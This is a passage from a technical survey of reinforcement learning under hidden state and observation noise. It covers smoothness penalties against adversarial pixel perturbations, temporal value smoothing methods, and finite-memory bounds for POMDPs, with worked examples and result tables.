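For stochastic policies, $D$ is a symmetric measure of the difference between the two action distributions. For deterministic policies, it is the squared distance between the two actions. They reason that continuous environments, such as simulated robots, often change smoothly from state to state, so similar states should call for similar actions. They report that the penalties improved data efficiency and robustness on such tasks.

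Zhang and colleagues tested their penalty on four Atari games, changing each pixel by up to 1/255. The table gives average scores over 50 episodes for three of the games, using the version of the penalty with the upper bound.

| Game | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, perturbed | With penalty, clean | With penalty, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
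| Bank Heist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,235 | 1,232 |

In the fourth game, Road Runner, the agent with the penalty scored about 44,700 on both clean and perturbed images. The method proved that no allowed perturbation could change any of the agent's actions in Pong and Freeway. It proved the same for 98.4% of decisions in Bank Heist and 47.5% in Road Runner. Simply training on perturbed images worked badly. In Pong, an agent trained this way averaged 10.1 on clean images and lost every point on perturbed ones.

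The Pong result is good evidence that the ordinary network was too steep. Another network won every point under perturbations of the same size, so those perturbations did not hide anything the agent needed. Results from the other games also support this explanation, but less strongly, because the penalty also lowered scores on unperturbed inputs in Freeway and Bank Heist.

### Why ordinary training leaves a network steep

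Li and colleagues suggest that a network can play well and still fail when its input changes slightly because ordinary training reduces an average error, which very narrow mistakes hardly affect. Suppose inputs lie on a line and "up" is better than "down" by 1 everywhere. A network gets this right except in spikes of width 0.00001, one every 0.01, where it prefers "down" by 1. The average error is only 0.002, but every input is within about 0.005 of a spike, so an adversary that can move the input that far can always trigger the wrong action.

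In one constructed environment, this can happen for any average error above zero, however small. If the largest error is small, and not just the average, damaging perturbations exist only near the boundaries between actions. The theorem shows that such spiky functions exist. It doesn't show that training produces them, though the Pong results suggest that it produces something similar.

They therefore train a deep Q-network to reduce something closer to its largest error:

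$$\sum_i\alpha_i\max_{\hat s\in B(s_i)}\Big|r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s'_i,a')-Q(\hat s,a_i)\Big|$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ favour the examples with the largest errors in each batch. In Pong with perturbations of up to 5/255, the earlier penalty method's score fell to −19.6, while the new one's stayed at 21.0. The new method kept this score only when it used an upper bound for the inner maximum. When it searched for bad inputs instead, its score also fell, to −21.0 at the same perturbation strength.

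In Freeway, the search version scored 34.0 on clean images and 33.7 under perturbations of 1/255. So an agent can be robust in this game without the lower clean score that came with the 2020 penalty. Across four Atari games and five random seeds, the clean and perturbed learning curves of Li and colleagues' agents overlapped, which supports their view that perturbations rarely have to change the right action in these games. The study does not vary how much of the state the input hides, so it cannot measure the effect of aliasing.

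### Lipschitz policy networks

A network's architecture can also limit its steepness directly. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) introduces SortRL, a policy network whose action scores are Lipschitz with constant 1, so no score can change by more than the largest change in any one pixel or other input.

Each unit in the network shifts its inputs by learned amounts, takes their absolute values, sorts those by size, and adds them up using fixed weights that sum to at most 1. None of these steps can increase the largest difference between two inputs, so stacking layers can't either.

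This makes robustness easy to check. If a perturbation changes each input by at most $\epsilon$, each action score also changes by at most $\epsilon$, and the best action's lead over the runner-up shrinks by at most $2\epsilon$, so the agent's choice stays the same under any perturbation smaller than half the lead. To resist changes of 5/255, for example, the best action needs a lead of just over 10/255, or about 0.039.

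The architecture is hard to train with reinforcement learning because its layers need normalisation that assumes a stable distribution of inputs. Nie and colleagues therefore first trained an ordinary network and recorded its decisions on clean inputs. They then trained SortRL to copy those decisions, with an extra loss that increased the chosen action's lead over the other actions. They report better robustness than earlier methods on classic control tasks and Atari games, especially under strong perturbations.

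Training a student network to copy a teacher only addresses how sharply the network's output changes with its input. If the teacher walks along a cliff edge, where a small error can make it fall, the student learns to walk there too. The network's architecture also can't supply information that the input lacks.

A network with a slope limit of 1 can still choose the best action in a task where the true values have a slope of 180, because its scores don't have to equal the values. Dividing all the values by 180 keeps the actions in the same order, but it also divides the best action's lead by 180, which leaves only a small safety margin.

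### What smoothness costs near aliased states

The corridor with the faint trace shows when a small safety margin becomes a problem. With two moves left, the images after green and after red differ by only 0.01 in one pixel, but walking on is worth +0.9 after green and −0.9 after red, while leaving is worth 0.

Suppose the agent walks on with probability $p_G$ after green and $p_R$ after red. Its expected value is

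$$\tfrac12(0.9\,p_G)-\tfrac12(0.9\,p_R)=0.45\,(p_G-p_R)$$

Now add a penalty of $\kappa$ times the total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at nearby inputs. If the allowed perturbations are at least 0.01, each of the two images belongs to the other's allowed set, so the penalty compares them. For $p_G \ge p_R$, the training objective on these two images becomes

$$(0.45-\kappa)\,(p_G-p_R)$$

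The best policy still treats the two images differently when $\kappa$ is below 0.45, but above that it gives both the same action and its expected value drops to 0. A hard limit on steepness has a similar effect. If the action probabilities can change by at most 10 times the distance between inputs, $p_G$ and $p_R$ can differ by at most 0.1, and the agent earns at most 0.045.

Whether this loss is a mistake depends on the perturbations the agent will meet. Once perturbations reach 0.005, or about 1.3 brightness levels out of 255, the possible readings for the two images overlap and the adversary can make the images identical, so no memoryless agent can use the trace reliably. At 0.01 the adversary can swap the images, and an agent that relies on the trace earns −0.45 on average, so ignoring the pixel is better. If the agent only sees clean images, a strong penalty lowers its average return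 by 0.45 with no benefit.

The same limit applies to SortRL. If two inputs are a distance $d$ apart and need different actions, the leads of the two correct actions can add up to at most $2d$. With $d = 0.01$ and equal leads, both decisions are guaranteed only against changes below 0.005, again about 1.3 brightness levels.

A policy penalty does no harm when nearly aliased states need the same action, even if their values are very different, as with the hidden switch that doubles all future rewards. The same is true of the penalty for deep Q-networks, because it concerns only how the actions rank. Shen and colleagues' penalty on action-values pulls the two states' values together even in this case, and so does Li and colleagues' loss. If two inputs belong to each other's allowed sets and have targets of +0.9 and −0.9, Li and colleagues' loss is smallest when both outputs are equal.

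When two states are exactly aliased, the network receives the same input for both, so its outputs are already identical and a smoothness penalty can neither improve nor worsen the agent's choice.

None of these studies measured the harm from smoothing on nearly aliased states, but they did find that smoothing can reduce reward elsewhere. In HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues found that the penalty raised the worst perturbed reward from −660 to 3,028 but cut the clean reward from 7,117 to 3,632. In Hopper, the strongest penalty they tried gave a clean reward of 1,436, compared with 3,705 at a better setting. Aliasing is unlikely to be the reason, because the observations in both tasks include velocities. In Humanoid, by contrast, the 2020 paper reports a higher clean reward with the penalty, 6,624 instead of 5,271.

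### Sensitivities after robust training

Agents with good scores under perturbation can still have sensitive directions. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looks for the direction in which a small change to the input most undermines the agent's original choice. If $a^*(s)$ is the preferred action at $s$ and $\hat s=s+\epsilon w$, this is the unit vector $w$ that maximises

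$$\max_a Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*(s))$$

Korkmaz uses "non-Lipschitz" to describe the input directions in which a network's decisions are most sensitive, although a network with the usual activation functions is always Lipschitz.

The method approximates each direction with a gradient $g_i$ at each state $s_i$ the agent visits. It averages the matrices $g_i g_i^\top$ and takes the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. This eigenvector has the same shape as the agent's input, so one can display it as an image of the pixels the agent is most sensitive to over a whole episode.

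Korkmaz reports that robustly trained agents on Atari games have different sensitive directions from ordinary agents, and that their sensitivity varies far more over time. So robust training seems to move some of the sensitivity instead of removing it. This is consistent with the proofs for Pong, which cover only perturbations up to a chosen size, because an agent can be safe within that limit and still be sensitive to larger changes.

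The method compares the network's outputs with each other, not with the true values, so it doesn't show whether a sensitivity is a mistake. In the corridor, an agent that correctly used the faint trace would be most sensitive to changes in that pixel.

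## Can smoothing values along the trajectory restore robustness?

Steepness penalties compare inputs that look alike, so they can erase a small visual difference that the agent needs. Temporal smoothing instead compares inputs that are close in time. In the corridor with the faint trace, the images after green and after red differ by only 0.01, but they never occur in the same run. With two moves left, the green image has a value of 0.9, and the image before it, also green, has a value of 0.81. Pulling each value estimate towards the previous step's estimate therefore keeps the green and red values apart.

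Smoothing relies on values changing gradually along a trajectory. If a step brings no reward and involves no chance, the Bellman equation reduces to $V(s_t)=\gamma V(s_{t+1})$, so the value grows by a factor of $1/\gamma$, or about 1% at $\gamma = 0.99$. Larger changes come from rewards and chance events, which a smoothing method must account for.

### Carrying the last estimate forward

When an agent collects a reward it expected, the value drops at once because it counts only future rewards, even though the screen may hardly change. Xu, Modayil and colleagues (2017) argue in *Natural Value Approximators* that such drops are hard for a neural network to learn because it initially gives similar outputs for similar inputs.

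Their method calculates the drop instead. Rearranging the Bellman equation for a single step turns the previous estimate $\hat V_{t-1}$ into a projection for the present:

$$U_t=\frac{\hat V_{t-1}-r_{t-1}}{\gamma}$$

The final estimate blends this projection with the network's direct estimate from the current input $x_t$:

$$\hat V_t=(1-\beta_t)\,V(x_t)+\beta_t\,U_t$$

The weight $\beta_t$ is between 0 and 1, and the agent learns to set it from the current input and recent rewards.

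In the original corridor, where the light leaves no trace, the four-frame stack still shows the colour after three moves, when the value is +0.53 or −0.53. Five moves later the stack is the same for both colours, so the best direct estimate is 0. Dividing the earlier estimate by 0.9 five times gives the exact value, +0.9 or −0.9.

Xu and colleagues give the example of an agent that crosses a foggy valley between two hilltops and must predict how many steps remain. Each step has a reward of −1, with no discounting. If all positions between 70 and 30 steps from the end look the same, the best single estimate there is −50, which is off by up to 20. An agent that remembers its last estimate before the fog and counts its steps makes no error.

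The projection is exact only if the last step was deterministic. Otherwise it is right on average over the possible next states. For example, if the last estimate was 0 and an unexpected reward of 1 arrives, the projection with $\gamma = 0.9$ becomes −1.11, even if the agent's prospects haven't changed. Dividing by $\gamma$ also magnifies old errors, by a factor of 1.8 over 60 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$.

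The agent therefore has to learn when to rely on the projection. Training adjusts the direct estimate to reduce $(1-\beta_t)(Z_t-V(x_t))^2$ and the weight $\beta_t$ to reduce $(Z_t-\hat V_t)^2$, where $Z_t$ is the learning target. The network then uses little of its capacity on inputs that the agent mostly ignores. Using one loss for both worked substantially worse, perhaps because training then pushed the direct estimate to cancel errors in the projection instead of making it accurate.

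Xu and colleagues added the method to A3C, an actor-critic agent, and trained it on 57 Atari games for 320 million frames each. The median score relative to human performance rose from 68.5% to 93.5% when test games started from positions taken from human play, and from 91.6% to 117.0% when they started with a random number of idle actions. A3C with an LSTM, which has a much larger memory, reached 81% when starting from the human positions.

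On a related measure, 16 games improved by 10% or more and three worsened by at least that much. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences in individual games could be due to chance. More accurate values did not always lead to a better score. Centipede had the largest reduction in value error, but its score fell slightly.

The gains may have little to do with hidden state. In a separate demonstration without aliasing, Xu and colleagues trained small networks to fit the values of a sequence of states with a few rewards, and the blended estimate had a tenth of the usual error. In the published NIPS reviews of *Natural Value Approximators* (2017), one reviewer asked for a comparison with frame stacking and noted that no Atari experiment showed the value estimates becoming smoother. Another thought the estimates might oscillate.

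### A Bellman equation that looks both ways

Temporal regularisation, which Thodoroff and colleagues proposed in 2018 alongside their claim about smoothness, changes the learning target instead. The target for the current state includes the value of the previous state as well as the next one:

$$r_t+\gamma\big((1-\beta)V(s_{t+1})+\beta V(s_{t-1})\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and $\beta = 0$ gives the ordinary target.

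To find what this converges to, one needs the probability of each possible previous state. Let $P(s,s')$ be the transition probabilities under a fixed policy and $\mu(s)$ the long-run share of time the agent spends in $s$. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the agent was in $s'$ one step ago if it is in $s$ now:

$$\tilde P(s,s')=\frac{\mu(s')\,P(s',s)}{\mu(s)}$$

These are the transition probabilities of the time-reversed chain, the process one would see by playing a film of the agent backwards. Averaging the target over both neighbours gives the operator

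$$\mathcal T_\beta v=r+\gamma\big((1-\beta)P+\beta\tilde P\big)v$$

Thodoroff and colleagues prove that applying this operator repeatedly leads to a single value function $v_\beta$, whatever the starting point. The rows of $P$ sum to 1. So do the rows of $\tilde P$, because the probabilities of all the ways of arriving in $s$ add up to $\mu(s)$. The mixture $M=(1-\beta)P+\beta\tilde P$ therefore replaces the value of each state with a weighted average of values. Take any two value functions $u$ and $v$, and let $\|\cdot\|$ be the largest difference in any state. An average of differences cannot exceed the largest one, so

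$$\|\mathcal T_\beta u-\mathcal T_\beta v\|=\gamma\,\|M(u-v)\|\le\gamma\,\|u-v\|$$

Each application shrinks the gap by at least a factor of $\gamma$, so all starting points lead to the same limit. The proof covers a fixed policy, and the paper does not provide a theory for agents that also improve their policy.

Suppose the agent cycles through states 1, 2 and 3 in that order. Leaving state 1 earns a reward of 1, the other moves earn nothing, and $\gamma = 0.9$.

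| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary values ($\beta = 0$) | 3.69 | 2.99 | 3.32 | 10 |
| Next and previous state equally ($\beta = 0.5$) | 3.79 | 3.10 | 3.10 | 10 |
| Previous state only ($\beta = 1$) | 3.69 | 3.32 | 2.99 | 10 |

State 3 should have a higher value than state 2 because it is closer to the reward. At $\beta = 0.5$ the two values are equal, and at $\beta = 1$ their order is reversed. The values still sum to 10 because the mixed chain spends the same share of time in each state as the original. The average value, weighted by time spent in each state, is always the average reward divided by $1-\gamma$, which here is $\tfrac13/0.1=3.33$.

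### When the bias disappears

Subtracting the equation for $v_\beta$ from the ordinary Bellman equation for $v$ gives the bias:

$$v-v_\beta=\gamma\beta\,(I-\gamma M)^{-1}(P-\tilde P)\,v$$

The term $(P-\tilde P)v$ is the expected value one step ahead minus the expected value one step back. If the two are equal in every state, smoothing causes no bias.

This always holds in a reversible chain, where the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ as often as from $s'$ to $s$. Then $\tilde P=P$, so the two operators are identical and have the same values. An agent that steps left or right at random with equal probability produces such a chain. The three-state cycle is not reversible, because the agent moves from 1 to 2 but never from 2 to 1.

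A skilled agent's path tends to be more like the cycle. The agent heads for rewards and rarely retraces its steps, so the values ahead of it differ systematically from those behind it. Thodoroff and colleagues acknowledge that the bias can harm learning in the long run and suggest lowering $\beta$ during training.

Temporal regularisation also does not separate aliased states. The value function still takes only the current input, so its output doesn't depend on how the agent got there. In the A/B/X example, where the agent starts in A or B and then sees the same input X, one-step learning gave A and B the same value of 0.45. If we set $\beta = 0.2$ and use the starting state's own value in place of the missing previous value, A and B are still equal, at 0.52. The value of X rises from 0.50, the best possible estimate, to 0.59.

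### The noisy walk and the Atari games

Several small experiments suggest that temporal regularisation makes learning steadier. In a three-state problem with one high-variance state, it lowered the error and variance of that state's value estimate over 100 runs. In a world of two rooms, where the agent walked at random and earned 1 at every step, it spread information faster, because an agent entering the second room for the first time could learn from the values of the room it had left. The method suits this problem because both rooms had similar values.

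The noisy walk is more directly relevant to hidden state. The agent moves along a line from 0 to 1, and its reward is its next position. The value estimate is $\theta x$, where $\theta$ is the only parameter and $x$ is the noisy position reading. Over 1,000 repetitions of 1,000 steps, the ordinary estimate of $\theta$ became less accurate as the noise increased, while the regularised estimate lost less accuracy.

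However, a calculation suggests that smoothing did not correct for the noise itself. Ordinary one-step learning settles where

$$\theta=\frac{\mathbb E[x_t r_t]}{\mathbb E[x_t^2]-\gamma\,\mathbb E[x_t x_{t+1}]}$$

Noise increases $\mathbb E[x_t^2]$ but does not change the other terms, which makes $\theta$ too small. If positions are spread evenly along the line and steps have a standard deviation of 0.05, sensor noise of 0.1 lowers $\theta$ from 18.6 to 11.9. Temporal regularisation replaces $\mathbb E[x_t x_{t+1}]$ with a mixture of it and $\mathbb E[x_t x_{t-1}]$. The two expectations are equal once the walk reaches its long-run distribution, so $\theta$ has the same error.

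The benefit must therefore have come from the learning process, either from the start of the walk or from less noisy updates. With $\beta = 0.2$, averaging two readings with independent noise reduces the variance that noise adds to the target by about a third.

For the Atari test, Thodoroff and colleagues used PPO with the usual four frames. They replaced the single previous value with a running average of all earlier values in the episode,

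$$\tilde v_t=(1-\rho)\,V(x_t)+\rho\,\tilde v_{t-1}$$

and used $\tilde v_{t-1}$ in the temporal-difference errors. (They call $\rho$ λ, but it is unrelated to the λ that controls bootstrapping.) They chose $\beta=\rho=0.2$, with a slow decay, using seven games and three random seeds, and then trained agents on a suite of games with ten seeds each. They report better performance on multiple games.

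The paper suggests that the method may help because it is robust to poor state information, since four frames may not contain the full state. But it also presents the method as a way to reduce variance, which would help even if the agent could see the full state. The experiment can't separate these explanations because every agent received four frames. Repeating it with one, two and eight frames, or with the emulator's memory as input, would show whether the benefit grows as more of the state is hidden.

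### A gate that learns when to look back

A fixed $\beta$ smooths every step equally, even when the value really does change. Thodoroff, Anand and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Value Functions*, replace it with a learned gate $g_t$ and smooth the estimate itself:

$$\hat V_t=g_t\,V(x_t)+(1-g_t)\,\hat V_{t-1}$$

A gate of 1 uses only the current input, and a gate of 0 copies the last estimate. If $Z_t$ is the target, the gate opens further when

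$$(Z_t-\hat V_t)\,(V(x_t)-\hat V_{t-1})>0$$

in other words, when giving the current input more weight would have brought the estimate closer to the target. Because $\hat V_t$ depends on the past, the same input can have different values in different runs, which temporal regularisation does not allow.

They tested this on a Y-shaped chain of states. At the fork, the agent goes up or down with equal probability. The upper branch ends with a reward of +1 and the lower one with −1. One state in each branch produces the same input, but the true values of these two states are 0.9 and −0.9. TD(0) and TD(λ) learned values near 0 for this input. The gated estimate had almost no error, because the gate closed at the aliased input and carried forward a value from just after the fork, where the agent could still tell the branches apart.

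A GRU, a common type of recurrent network, also solved the task but took ten times as many episodes. The Y-chain favours the gate because it only requires copying an old value. The gate also needs an accurate value to copy, and one-step bootstrapping through an aliased input can spoil the values of the states before it, as in the A/B/X example. The experiment used targets with λ = 0.9, and Thodoroff and colleagues found that the gate was easier to learn with longer targets.

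Unlike natural value approximators, recurrent value functions don't adjust the old estimate for rewards or discounting. In the corridor, copying the value from after the third move gives ±0.53 with two moves left, although the true value is ±0.9. The 2019 paper mentions subtracting the reward as a possible extension.

There is a convergence proof, but it assumes a fixed policy, fixed gates and a separate table entry for each state. It also requires all rewards to be positive and the smallest to be more than $\gamma$ times the largest, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ they must differ by less than 1%. Adding a large enough constant to every reward would meet this requirement, if one knew their range.

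The larger tests used simulated robots, with and without Gaussian noise in the sensor readings. (The paper gives the size of the noise as 1 in one place and 0.1 in another.) Without noise, the gate helped PPO only slightly. With noise, ordinary PPO did much worse, and PPO with the gate scored significantly higher on every task, averaged over 20 random seeds. PPO with the gate also beat two versions of PPO with an LSTM, though one could learn from only five steps of history at a time. Giving ordinary PPO a larger network did not close the gap.

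In Hopper, a one-legged robot, the gate opened as the robot took off or landed and closed while it was in the air. This fits the idea that the agent needs fresh information mainly when its situation is about to change. But the noise in these experiments was independent from step to step, so an average over several steps gives a better estimate than a single reading. Averaging would not reveal a hidden timer or an object off screen.

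### Skipping aliased inputs

An agent that knows which inputs are aliased can leave them out of learning altogether. Anand and Precup (2021), in *Preferential Temporal Difference Learning*, give each input a preference $f(x)$ between 0 and 1. It controls how much the agent bootstraps from that input's value,

$$G^f_t=r_t+\gamma\big(f(x_{t+1})\,V(x_{t+1})+(1-f(x_{t+1}))\,G^f_{t+1}\big)$$

and also how much the agent updates that value:

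$$V(x_t)\leftarrow V(x_t)+\eta\,f(x_t)\,\big(G^f_t-V(x_t)\big)$$

In the A/B/X example, if the preference is 1 for A and B and 0 for X, the target for A skips X and reaches the final reward, so A gets its true value of 0.9 and B gets 0. X keeps its initial value because the agent neither updates nor uses it.

Setting λ to 1 at X and 0 elsewhere would give the same targets for A and B. That would be enough with a table, but in a network or a linear model, inputs share weights, so updating the value of X also disturbs the values of A and B. Preferential learning avoids this by not updating X.

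Skipping updates also affects whether learning converges. Anand and Precup prove that their expected updates converge with a linear model. They contrast this with a known two-state example in which TD(λ) fails to converge when λ varies between states. The model represents the two states by the numbers 0.5 and 1, and learning converges only if a certain average is positive. That average is −0.043 for TD(λ) and 0.009 for the preferential version.

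The main test was a corridor of 5 to 25 states between an informative starting state and a reward of +2 or −1. The agent observed only noise in the corridor. The error of TD(λ) at the informative states grew with the corridor's length, and more training stopped reducing it, even though λ was 1 throughout the corridor. The preferential method kept the error low. A more complicated method with two settings for each state learned slightly faster.

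The preferential method also had the lowest error in grids of up to 16 by 16 squares where some squares gave only noise. With small neural networks, its error was high only in the largest grid, when the network had four or fewer hidden units.

All of these tests measured the values of informative states under a random policy, and the experimenters set the preferences by hand, knowing which states were aliased. Anand and Precup leave learning the preferences to future work. Allen and colleagues' disagreement measure would not be enough alone, because it doesn't show which input is aliased.

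### Where past values do not help

Too much smoothing can shift blame onto the wrong actions. Suppose an agent walks along a cliff edge with a value of 10, slips, and has a value of 0 from then on. Without discounting, the temporal-difference error for the fatal step is −10, which teaches the actor to avoid that action. With the gate fixed at 0.2, the estimate falls only to 8, then 6.4, then 5.1. The error for the fatal step is then −2, and the rest of the blame goes to later actions that could not have prevented the fall. PPO adds later errors to each step's total, which at λ = 0.95 brings the fatal step back to −8.3, but the harmless actions after it still look bad.

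A learned gate can open at the edge if the input shows that the agent has slipped. If a hidden switch changes the value without changing the input, neither the old estimate nor the current input reflects the new value.

A single remembered value may also be useless. In Parity Check, where only the two colours together predict the reward, the value estimate stays at 0 after the first colour. Carrying that estimate forward doesn't help the agent, which has to remember the colour itself. In the two-state problem where each state needs a different action, an agent that always acts correctly has a value of 10 in both states, so knowing the value doesn't help it choose an action.

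These limits matter for brittleness because an actor-critic agent doesn't use its critic after training. In the A3C experiments, the actor still chose actions from the network's current features, so a small change to the image could still mislead it. Training with a better critic may produce a better policy, as Gözel's results suggest, but the noisy-robot experiments measured learning under noise, not how a trained agent responds to a change it didn't encounter during training.

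A deep Q-network chooses actions using its value estimates, and Xu and colleagues sketch an extension of their method to action-values. This version is harder to train because the network learns from randomly drawn transitions, which come without the estimates from earlier steps. They also leave this extension to future work.

### Smoothing beliefs and actions

In the published NIPS reviews of *Temporal Regularization for Markov Decision Process* (2018), one reviewer thought the paper could open a new area of research. An overlapping group of researchers later published papers on recurrent value functions and preferential learning, but neither paper compares its method with temporal regularisation. The methods in two more recent papers smooth something other than values.

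*ESCORT* (2025), a method for tracking belief states, penalises large jumps between successive beliefs. It measures the Wasserstein distance between them along selected directions, so that some parts of the belief can change more freely than others. The cliff problem also applies here, because a correct belief should jump when a decisive observation arrives.

Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, smooth the policy's actions. If $\mu(s)$ is now the action that the policy chooses in state $s$, the penalty is the average squared change from one step to the next:

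$$L_T=\mathbb E\,\|\mu(s_t)-\mu(s_{t+1})\|^2$$

They prove that this also limits differences between separate trajectories. If two states can lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls both of their actions towards the action in that next state, and so towards each other. The bound is $L_S\le 2L_T$, where $L_S$ is the average squared difference between the actions in such pairs.

To test robustness, Ahn and colleagues trained agents on clean observations and then added noise of up to half a standard deviation to each sensor reading. They used PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), another common method for continuous actions. The table gives average returns over ten training runs.

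| Task and method | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, noisy | Smoothed, clean | Smoothed, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 2,658 | 1,343 | 3,002 | 1,743 |
| Hopper, SAC | 2,656 | 1,114 | 3,046 | 1,846 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 3,510 | 1,652 | 4,071 | 2,427 |
| Walker2d, SAC | 4,189 | 2,902 | 4,714 | 3,583 |

Under noise, the ordinary agents lost 31% to 58% of their return, and the smoothed agents lost 24% to 42%. The noisy returns differ clearly only for SAC on Hopper, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap in the other three cases. Still, this is a direct test of brittleness, and smoothing along the trajectory helped without lowering the clean return.

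Strong smoothing from the start of training could still reduce returns. On Ant, a four-legged robot, SAC's return fell from 3,656 to 2,572 when the penalty had its full weight throughout, but was 4,251 when the weight rose gradually from zero. Early in training, the agent apparently needs to be free to change its actions abruptly to find out what works.

The inequality compares only states that can lead to the same next state. In the corridor with the faint trace, green and red runs never reach the same state, so the penalty doesn't directly push their actions to be similar, whereas a penalty on nearby images would. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't guarantee robustness if noise makes a green image look red.

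## How much history would be enough?

A longer window of past observations and actions addresses hidden state more directly than smoothing does. How long the window has to be depends on how quickly the past stops mattering, and in some tasks it never does.

### Windows that determine the state

Efroni, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory*, study frame stacking formally. They call a POMDP $m$-step decodable if some function $\phi$, which the agent doesn't know, recovers the current state exactly from the last $m$ observations and the actions between them:

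$$s_t = \phi(o_{t-m+1}, a_{t-m+1}, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

This condition has to hold for every history that can occur. The motivating example is a robot that has to infer its velocity from recent camera images.

If a problem is $m$-step decodable, its windows form an ordinary MDP, and an optimal policy for that MDP is optimal for the original problem. The value function over windows can still be steep. In the corridor with the faint trace, one pixel reveals the colour, so the problem is decodable, but its value function needs $L \ge 180$.

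In a small problem, the agent can treat each window as a separate state. With $O$ observations and $A$ actions, there are up to $O^m A^{m-1}$ windows, which is hopeless for images. The main result of Efroni and colleagues removes the dependence on $O$. Their algorithm, m-GOLF, starts with a set of candidate action-value functions. In each round it picks the candidate that predicts the highest return, collects data with that candidate's policy, and discards candidates that fit the Bellman equation badly. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it finds a policy within about $\epsilon$ of the optimal return after a number of rounds of order

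$$\frac{H^2 A^m S}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{\mathcal N}{\delta}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $S$ is the number of hidden states, and $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the function class. The total reward in an episode is at most 1.

The factor $A^m$ arises because the algorithm collects data by interrupting the policy and acting at random over the last $m$ steps. A window policy acts on old observations, so its next action depends on the past even when the current state is known. Earlier proofs relied on the past and the future being independent given the state, which does not hold for such a policy. Efroni and colleagues construct a problem with $m = 2$ where one earlier algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to $O$.

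They also prove that some decodable problems require on the order of $A^m$ samples with any algorithm. Suppose only one sequence of $m$ button presses opens a combination lock, and the agent gets no hints along the way. It then has to try a large share of the sequences. With the 18 actions of some Atari games, there are about 105,000 sequences of length 4 and 3.6 trillion of length 10.

### How a filter forgets

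A noisy sensor may prevent any finite window from determining the state exactly, but a window can still determine the belief closely enough. A filter updates the belief with each new action and observation. It is stable if different starting beliefs converge when it updates them with the same actions and observations.

Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, model a machine that is either working or broken. In one of their settings, if nobody repairs the machine, it will be working at the next step with probability 0.6 if it is working now and 0.1 if it is broken. A sensor reports the machine's condition correctly 70% of the time. Suppose one observer starts 90% sure that the machine works, another starts 10% sure, and both see the same six readings.

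| Reading | First observer's belief that it works | Second observer's belief | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Working | 0.740 | 0.292 | 0.449 |
| Working | 0.674 | 0.432 | 0.242 |
| Broken | 0.250 | 0.165 | 0.084 |
| Broken | 0.111 | 0.087 | 0.023 |
| Working | 0.300 | 0.281 | 0.019 |
| Broken | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.005 |

For the first row, the machine's dynamics change the beliefs from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.55 and 0.15. Bayes' rule then gives 0.740 and 0.292. The dynamics halve the difference between the beliefs at every step, while a reading can shrink or widen it. The fifth reading, for example, widens it from 0.012 to 0.019.

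An agent that remembers only the last six steps can assume almost any belief at the start of that window and still end up close to the correct one. Since the optimal value is Lipschitz in the belief, a small error in the belief leads to only a small loss in value.

### A bound on the loss

Kara and Yüksel analyse Q-learning with a separate table entry for every window of $N+1$ observations and $N$ actions. They work with costs instead of rewards. Compared with the best policy that uses the full history, the learned policy's expected extra discounted cost is at most

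$$\frac{4\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^N,\qquad \alpha=(1-\delta_T)(2-\delta_O)$$

counted from the moment the first window is full. Here $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The bound requires $\alpha < 1$.

$\delta_T$ measures how much the next-state distributions of different states overlap. For two states and one action, the overlap is the sum, over all next states, of the smaller of the two probabilities of reaching that state. $\delta_T$ is the smallest overlap over all pairs of states and all actions, and $\delta_O$ is the same quantity for observations. The machine's overlap is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 without repair and also 0.5 with repair. The sensor's overlap is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so $\alpha = 0.5 \times 1.4 = 0.7$.

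The bound is loose for short windows. With the example's discount factor of 0.8 and largest cost of 4, no policy can have a total discounted cost above 20. The bound drops below 20 only at $N = 9$ and reaches 1% of 20 only at $N = 22$. In simulations, longer windows also reduced the loss in two settings with $\alpha$ above 1, where the bound gives no guarantee.

The analysis also shows that Q-learning converges to values computed as if the belief at the start of every window were the long-run distribution of states under the exploration policy. This is why the learned values depended so heavily on exploration in the two-state example of Singh and colleagues, where the window was a single observation. In a longer window, later evidence corrects the wrong starting belief, so exploration matters less.

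The earlier *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (Kara and Yüksel, 2020) assumes a known model and gives a bound on the loss that shrinks as $(\alpha\gamma)^N$, but it requires $\gamma < 1/(4K+1)$, where $K$ limits how sensitive the next belief's distribution is to the current belief. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $K$ would have to be below 0.0026. The 2021 bound works for every discount factor below 1.

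### Informative observations

A better sensor raises $\alpha$ and so weakens the guarantee. With a perfect sensor, $\delta_O = 0$ and the machine's $\alpha$ rises from 0.7 to 1, so the bound no longer shrinks, even though a single reading now reveals the state. This is because the bound relies on the dynamics to mix the states and is derived by assuming that each reading might push the beliefs apart.

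Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, criticise this kind of condition and replace it with one on the observations alone. A POMDP is $\xi$-observable if, for any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$,

$$\lVert \mathbb O^\top b-\mathbb O^\top b'\rVert_1 \ge \xi\,\lVert b-b'\rVert_1$$

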